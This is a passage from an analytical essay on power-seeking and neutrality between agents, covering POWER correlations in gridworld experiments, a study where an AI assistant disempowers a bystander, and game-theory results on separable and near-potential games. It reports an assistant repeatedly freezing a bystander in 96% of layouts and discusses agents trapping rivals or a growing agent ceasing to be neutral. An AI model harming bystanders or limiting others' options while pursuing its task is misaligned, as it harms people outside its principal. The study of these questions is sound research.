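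| Cells A can reach | A's POWER | H's POWER | H's POWER if only its own cell matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.595 | 0.667 |

H does worse as A's options increase because averages over more positions differ less, so H gains less by choosing between its cells. A's POWER is *a*/(*a* + 1) however many cells H can reach, which fits the finding that A's POWER barely depended on H's position. On a 3×3 grid, an agent can reach three cells from a corner, four from an edge and five from the centre, including its own. The same calculation gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6, not far from the measured −0.5.

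In this version, H would gain by limiting A's options. Reducing them from two cells to one would raise H's POWER from 0.617 to 0.667. A would gain nothing by limiting H's options. Only H would be an effective competitor, because it learned first. If A had learned first, their roles would be reversed.

Now suppose each agent's reward depends only on its own cell, and the agents can still pass through each other. Write *x* for H's cell and *x*′ for a cell it can reach in one step. The most H can get from *x* satisfies

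*V*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) + *γ* × the largest *V*(*x*′)

This equation doesn't include A's position, so H's best policy ignores A and remains the best after A has learned. The same holds for A. Neither agent can change the other's reward, so their payoffs are fully independent. Each agent's POWER varies only with its own cell, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER over all 81 combinations of cells is exactly zero.

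The negative correlations in the experiments without blocking therefore depend on each agent caring where the other is. That may still be the right model for some agents. An agent with a goal about how the whole world is arranged, such as filling it with paperclips, cares about everything that others move. Gallow's agent, which only wants to deliver milk quickly, is more like an agent whose reward depends only on its own cell. Harris and Suo's results extend to agents with unrelated goals only if those goals cover many of the same facts.

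How much A gains from blocking a corridor probably also depends on whether H's position affects A's reward. A far-sighted agent looks for the best state it can stay in. If H's position does affect A's reward, trapping H lets A stay in joint states that H would otherwise leave. If A's reward depends only on its own cell, H's position matters to A only when H is in the way.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

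Harris and Suo say their findings are satisfying as existence proofs, but rest on anecdotal examples and not a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to report only a handful in detail. The reported experiments drew every reward from a uniform distribution. Harris and Suo expect real rewards to be sparser and often to follow a power law, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest.

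Harris and Suo also accept that correlation is too crude a measure of alignment to use in practice, because two agents' goals can be highly correlated overall and still conflict over the outcomes that A likes best. The figure of 0.2 depends strongly on how they mixed identical and unrelated goals, so another way of producing the same goal correlation could give a different threshold.

The order of learning puts H at a severe disadvantage because H never gets to respond to A. A's behaviour before it has learned anything also matters, since in early tests H was easier to exploit if it had trained against an A that followed a fixed rule instead of moving at random. Harris and Suo think the setup suits the extreme case of an AI system that learns far faster than people, but concede that it is of little use for studying roughly equal opponents, such as two chess players.

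An earlier definition, which Stavrianos proposed with Turner in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), does allow for equal opponents. A player's POWER is the highest expected payoff available against the others' current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. In a constant-sum game, the players' POWERs add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only in a Nash equilibrium.

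Matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, shows why. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If both always play heads, Alice already gets 1 and Bob could get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. If both toss fair coins, neither can average more than ½, and the total falls to 1. As the players improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Once there are no mistakes left to exploit, one player's POWER can rise only if the other's falls.

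This proof covers only agents whose interests are completely opposed. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, proposes that the scarcity of POWER depends on how aligned the agents are, but leaves this as a hypothesis. In games with fully independent payoffs, each player's POWER is the average value of their own best action, whatever anyone else does. The total is therefore fixed, but no player can gain POWER at another's expense, so a fixed total is not enough for scarcity.

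### Blocking when each agent cares only about its own position

Agents that can't share a cell can affect each other even if their rewards depend only on their own positions. In an open layout the effect is tiny. A far-sighted agent walks to its favourite cell and stays there. Among 31 cells, two agents with unrelated goals have the same favourite with probability 1/31. The one that arrives second takes its next favourite, which has a reward 1/32 lower on average. So even an agent that always arrived second would lose only about 0.001 per step on average.

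In a maze, one agent can do much more harm. Suppose A's favourite cell is the mouth of a two-cell dead end, and H is inside. If H could get out, the best of the 30 cells not occupied by A would give it 0.97 on average. Trapped, H gets an average of 0.67. A gains nothing from H's loss, because A would have stood there anyway, like Bob in the doorway. If A's favourite cell is somewhere else, A can't occupy it while blocking the corridor. A far-sighted agent of this kind would gain from deliberately blocking H only if it could shut H in without staying to guard it, and only if H would otherwise get in its way.

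There seems to be no independent replication of Harris and Suo's experiments. The closest later test, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), used agents whose goals were more separate than in those experiments. It placed a simulated user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5×5 grid. The user and the bystander each earned 1 point for reaching their own goal cell, after which a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant was trained to help the user, with no weight given to the bystander.

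They measured empowerment instead of POWER. Empowerment is how much knowing an agent's next few moves helps predict the resulting state. If the same thing happens whatever the bystander does, its empowerment is zero. A layout counted as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random. The table gives the percentage of disempowering layouts out of 100 per row. In the first column, the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment. In the second, it inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

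| What the assistant could do | Maximise empowerment | Infer the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these percentages are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues count any fall in the bystander's empowerment, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. Because they compare the trained assistant with a random one, they also count some failures to help. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user, whereas a random assistant would sometimes have moved it.

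When it could freeze the bystander for three steps, the assistant that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, repeatedly freezing it when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the user's progress. With the same power, the assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it may have had less reason to stop it. Of the two assistants, only the one that inferred the user's goal did more harm when given more power over the bystander.

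In a preliminary experiment, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This substantially reduced the harm to the bystander, but the user then earned significantly less reward. The user had apparently been gaining from the limits on the bystander, even though each cared only about reaching its own cell. But the bystander followed a fixed planning method and never learned to respond to the assistant, so these experiments don't show how two adapting agents would treat each other.

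### The missing experiment

Harris and Suo's results show that one agent's options can be bad for another even when the agents are indifferent to each other and have uncorrelated goals. This is not evidence against the structural definition of neutrality, because the payoffs were never separable and the effect disappears when payoffs are fully independent. The results also give two different zero points for a scale from hostile to friendly. On the 3×3 grid, the agents' goals were neutral at a correlation of 0, but their POWERs were neutral only at a goal correlation of about 0.2.

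Under the behavioural definition, the answer differs for each agent. Once H's policy is frozen, H is non-reactive, so A can treat H as part of the environment. H can't treat A that way, because A's policy depends on H's.

We don't yet know whether blocking alone would make two agents with separate goals compete. The maze experiments can vary in two ways, which gives four cases. When two figures are given, the first is for short-sighted agents.

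| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards depend on both positions | −0.54, −0.32 | −0.45, −0.45 |
| Rewards depend on own position only | 0, by the proof above | Not measured |

Testing the missing case would only require changing the reward functions. The resulting correlation should be compared with −1/30 (about −0.03) instead of zero. When two agents can't share a cell, only one can be in the best cell at a time, which produces this small negative correlation even if neither affects the other's movements.

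A correlation can't separate harm to H from a gain to A, so the experiment should also let A give up some of its reward to lock a door from anywhere in the maze. The most reward A will give up shows how much it expects to gain by limiting H's options, as with the option to disconnect the other agent in the test proposed earlier. The experimenters should also reverse the order of learning and let both agents keep adapting until neither can improve.

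If reward depends only on an agent's own position, a far-sighted A should almost never give up reward to lock the door in an open layout, where H's presence lowers A's reward by at most 0.001 per step. A should do so more often in a maze with many narrow passages, where H might stand between A and the cell it wants to reach. If A locked the door just as often in the open layout, something other than blocking would have to explain the competition.

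## Is exact neutrality too rare to matter?

Alice and Bob are two far-sighted agents on an open grid of 31 cells. They can't occupy the same cell, and each cares only about its own position. Each lowers the other's reward by about 0.001 per step at most, but their payoffs still aren't separable, because what Alice gains by walking to a cell depends on whether Bob is standing in it. Almost any two agents in the same world would fail a test this strict, which suggests that neutrality may be too unstable to be a useful category.

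Calling neutrality "unstable" can mean that almost any small change to the payoffs would destroy it, that it would disappear once the model included shared resources or later moves, or that the agents have a reason to stop being neutral. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### Counting the free numbers

Counting the payoffs we can choose freely gives the best evidence that small changes destroy neutrality. If Alice has *m* actions and Bob has *n*, the table has *mn* cells with two payoffs each, so a game consists of 2*mn* numbers.

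In a separable game, *m* values of *f* and *n* values of *g* determine all of Alice's payoffs. Raising every *f* by 1 and lowering every *g* by 1 leaves her payoffs unchanged, so only *m* + *n* − 1 of these numbers are free. The same is true for Bob, so the game has 2(*m* + *n* − 1) free numbers in total. If payoffs are fully independent, each player has one number for each of their own actions.

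| Kind of game | Free numbers | 2×2 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any game | 2*mn* | 8 | 200 |
| Strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game | *mn* + *m* + *n* − 1 | 7 | 119 |
| Completely adversarial | *mn* + 2 | 6 | 102 |
| Separable | 2(*m* + *n* − 1) | 6 | 38 |
| Fully independent | *m* + *n* | 4 | 20 |

The second row matches Candogan and colleagues' count for players with equal numbers of actions. In the third row, Alice's payoffs can take any values, and Bob's are related to hers by a line with negative slope, which adds two more numbers, the slope and the intercept.

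Separable games have fewer free numbers than games in general, so they take up no volume in the space of all games, just as a line has no area. If we draw every payoff independently from a continuous range, the chance of getting a separable game is therefore zero. The rows differ in how many equations must hold exactly for a game to be separable, from 2 for a 2×2 game to 162 for a 10×10 game.

Completely adversarial games also have no volume, yet game theorists still find the category useful. If one payoff in matching pennies changes by a millionth, the outcomes no longer lie on a straight line and the game is no longer completely adversarial. In the 2×2 case, completely adversarial games have exactly as many free parameters as separable games. In larger games, separable games have far fewer, so the objection to neutrality is stronger there.

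The count also ignores the fact that many payoffs can share a cause. If Alice and Bob each have ten programs to choose from and use separate connections, that separation alone makes all 162 equations hold. Many ordinary changes leave the connections separate. If Alice's provider doubles its price or one of her programs gets slower, her *f* changes but her choice still has nothing to do with Bob's. The count measures how many changes would destroy separability if all were equally likely, not how often such changes happen.

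### Close enough to neutral

The effects that do cross from one agent to another may be too small to matter. Suppose Alice's best action leads her other action by 3, and Bob can shift that lead by at most 1 in either direction. The lead then lies between 2 and 4, so she makes the same choice whatever he does. Here are payoffs for Alice that fit this description:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
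| **Alice: top** | 4 | −98 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 0 | −100 |

Alice should always choose top, but Bob still lowers her payoff by 102 when he moves right. Near neutrality between decisions therefore allows as much harm as exact separability does.

More generally, we can compare the real game with a nearby separable one. Let *L* be the lead of Alice's best action over her next best in the separable game, and let *δ* be the largest difference between the two games in her gain from switching actions. If *δ* is smaller than *L*, that best action is dominant in the real game too. If *δ* is larger, she loses at most *δ* − *L* by always choosing it instead of her best reply to Bob, so learning his choice in advance is worth at most that much to her. Rescaling her payoffs multiplies *L* and *δ* by the same number, so the ratio *δ*/*L* doesn't depend on the units.

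Whether a small influence matters depends on how close the decision is without it. In a 2×2 game, *L* is the absolute value of Alice's average gain from switching actions, and *δ*, which measures Bob's influence on her decision, is half the difference between her two gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains Alice 2 if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, so *L* is 1.5 and *δ* is 0.5. If defecting also takes effort that lowers her payoff by 1.5, *δ* is still 0.5, but *L* is zero and her best action depends entirely on what Bob does.

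Small influences can also add up. If each neighbour can shift Alice's lead of 3 by at most 1, she can ignore any one of them, but four neighbours acting together can change her decision. The electricity customer in a large city is in this position, because all the other customers together largely determine the price. An agent can therefore be nearly neutral towards each member of a group but not towards the group as a whole.

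### What closeness guarantees

Candogan and others have proved several results about games that are close to a potential game, which is a game strategically equivalent to a common-payoff game. They use *ε*-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than *ε* by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is an *ε*-equilibrium with *ε* equal to zero.

In their paper on decomposing games, Candogan and colleagues show that if no payoff differs by more than *ε*₀ between two games, every Nash equilibrium of one is a 2*ε*₀-equilibrium of the other. The factor of 2 arises because a player's gain from switching strategies is the difference between two payoffs, each of which can be off by *ε*₀. They use this result to find approximate equilibria of a game from the equilibria of the closest potential game. The proof doesn't require the second game to be a potential game, so the result also applies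 to a game close to a separable or fully independent one.

If the nearby game is fully independent, closeness in payoffs also limits harm. Each of Alice's payoffs is then within *ε*₀ of a number that Bob can't affect, so he can change her payoff by at most 2*ε*₀.

Players may not start at an equilibrium, so where they end up also matters. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) studies players who take turns in random order, each switching to an action that raises their payoff given what the others are doing. It measures the distance between two games by the largest difference in any player's gain from switching.

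They prove that if a game is within *δ* of a potential game, play eventually stays among the *δh*-equilibria, where *h* is the number of cells in the table. The proof looks at players who keep switching and return to where they started:

1. In a potential game, the gains from the switches around such a loop add up to zero.
2. In the nearby game, each gain can differ by at most *δ*, so the gains around a loop of *N* switches add up to at most *Nδ*.
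3. Players switch only when they gain, so no single switch in the loop can gain more than *Nδ*.
4. A loop that doesn't repeat a cell has at most *h* switches, so no gain is larger than *δh*.

The guarantee is 4*δ* in a 2×2 game and 100*δ* in a 10×10 game, so it can be weak in large games even when *δ* is small.

Every separable game is a potential game, so all of this holds for games close to a separable one. In a separable game, each player's own gains around a loop add up to zero, whereas in other potential games only the players' combined gains have to. Each player switches twice in a loop of a 2×2 game, so the guarantee improves from 4*δ* to 2*δ*. If *δ* is smaller than *L* for both players, they can't go round in a loop, because each reaches their dominant action the first time they choose a best response and then stays there.

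The results don't hold in reverse, so closeness to a potential game is not evidence of neutrality. The two drivers choosing a side of the road are in a common-payoff game, so their distance from a potential game is zero, yet neither has a lead to rely on.

Closeness between games of other kinds may guarantee much less about how play develops. Candogan and colleagues give this example, where *θ* is a very small number:

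| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 1, 0 | *θ*, 2 |

If *θ* is 0.001, bottom is Alice's dominant action, and play ends at the bottom right. If *θ* is −0.001, Alice moves from there to the top, Bob responds by moving left, Alice returns to the bottom, Bob moves right, and the cycle repeats forever. A change of 0.002 in one payoff has such a large effect because Alice is almost indifferent when Bob plays right, while Bob's best action depends heavily on hers.

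Two agents don't have this problem if their payoffs are separable and each one's best action is clearly better than its alternatives. As Candogan and colleagues note, if no player is ever indifferent between two actions, a small enough change in payoffs doesn't alter which of the two a player prefers. So even though small changes easily break exact separability, the behaviour that made it interesting can survive them.

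### Neutral in one model and competitive in another

A payoff table may leave something out, and small changes to its payoffs don't account for that. Suppose Alice and Bob own neighbouring plots of land. Each can build a small house, worth 4 to its owner, or a large one, worth 6. Neither cares what the other builds, so their payoffs are independent and both build large houses.

In a version of the model that runs a year longer, the strip of land between them comes up for sale. It would be worth 6 to either of them, but only someone who has built a small house has money left to bid. A single bidder gets the strip for almost nothing, while two bidders raise the price until neither gains anything by buying it.

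| | Bob: large | Bob: small |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: large** | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **Alice: small** | 10, 6 | 4, 4 |

Alice now gains 4 by building small if Bob builds large, and loses 2 if he builds small. Once both have built small houses, she would gain 6 if Bob lost his savings the day before the sale. She has become an effective competitor, although she is still indifferent to how well he does.

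The argument from shared resources supports this kind of instability, because it too adds something to the model, namely a common limit.

Adding options can make a separable table non-separable, but not the reverse. If we treat each complete plan, such as "build small and bid", as a single action, the old table is part of the new one, because the houses are worth what they were before if nobody bids. Any block of four cells that failed the test before therefore still fails it. A router that divides a shared connection isn't a counterexample, because it changes the payoffs of actions that Alice and Bob already had.

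The most complete payoff table for two agents who could ever affect each other is therefore very unlikely to be separable. But the added detail doesn't always change a decision. If the strip comes up for sale with probability *q*, building small gains Alice 6*q* − 2 when Bob builds large, and still loses her 2 when he builds small. The sale makes the payoffs non-separable at any *q* above zero, but building large remains her dominant action as long as *q* is below one third.

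### Agents, or agents in a setting?

Alice and Bob have the same goals in both versions of the story, and their indifference is the same whether or not the land is for sale. But whether their payoffs are separable depends on the setting. A claim that two agents are structurally neutral is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the choices and the period it covers, much as Demski prefers to say "zero-sum in" some named thing.

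Leaving options out of the table doesn't make two agents neutral. A table is useful for predicting Bob only if it contains the options he will consider. If he knows about the sale and Alice doesn't, he builds a small house, waits a year and gets 10. Alice thinks their choices are unrelated, but Bob is relying on her to spend her savings.

The other categories depend on the setting too. Two burglars carrying a safe have the same interest until they divide what is inside. Two chess players are completely opposed over the result of the game, but both want to leave the building if it catches fire. If "neutral" is useless because a larger model can change the classification, then so are "completely adversarial" and "common-payoff".

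Ecologists have a comparable category, neutralism, and a similar difficulty with it. They classify the effect of each species on another as positive, negative or zero, which gives nine combinations, or six if the order of the species doesn't matter, according to *Metabolic Network Modeling of Microbial Interactions in Natural and Engineered Environmental Systems*. Neutralism is the case with no effect either way. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Species Interactions* gives the example of two species whose niches don't overlap. Neutralism is very hard to demonstrate because no field study can rule out every indirect effect, so in practice ecologists use the word for effects too small to matter. The test can be exact inside a model. *MIMEco*, a program that simulates the metabolism of two organisms, reports neutralism if both can simultaneously do as well together as each does alone. That is closer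 to fully independent payoffs than to separable ones, since it concerns how well each organism does and not what it should do. The signs also depend on the setting. *Substrate complexity and species number jointly shift the balance* reports that, among the same bacterial species, 11.1% of the interactions found were positive when the food was a simple sugar, but 71.4% were positive when it was chitin, the tough material in insect shells. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers defined an interaction.

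### Do the agents have a reason to leave?

The count of free numbers and the extended table don't show that the agents themselves would end neutrality. In a separable game without ties, they have no reason to, because each has a dominant action. If Bob chooses the wrong action by mistake, Alice's best action stays the same and Bob does best to correct himself. The two drivers' equilibrium is less stable, because if one driver changes sides and stays there, the other has to follow, and they end up at a different equilibrium.

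An agent can leave neutrality only by using, not just having, an option outside the original table, such as seizing what the other owns. Suppose Alice's good software is worth 10 to her and her poor software 9, and both are worth 0 if Bob cuts off her separate connection. She gains 1 from the good software if he leaves her alone and 0 if he doesn't, so the payoffs aren't separable. But cutting her off would lower Bob's payoff by 1, so he never does it. The two therefore still behave as neutral agents would, even though they are no longer exactly neutral.

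An argument that Bob has a reason to leave must show that he would gain more than he loses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem shows this for an agent that can get useful resources from a region it doesn't care about, and the case where Alice attacks early because Bob will soon be much stronger shows it too. Harris and Suo's maze experiments provide weaker support because they didn't measure what either agent would give up to limit the other's options.

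Agents can have a reason to leave neutrality without having a reason to compete. When Alice and Bob swapped fruit, both gained by becoming dependent on each other. Agents can also have a reason to enter neutrality. The router that made Alice and Bob's payoffs independent raised each payoff from 4 to 5, so either would have given up as much as 1 unit of payoff to have it installed. Fences, property lines and reserved time slots on a shared machine also make people less dependent on each other's choices, and people work to maintain them because they would rather not have to think about what their neighbours will do.

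So which way agents move depends on what they would gain by interfering and how hard it would be, and both can change while their goals stay the same. An indifferent agent that is becoming more capable may therefore be a neutral neighbour for years and then stop being one, with no change in attitude for Alice to notice.
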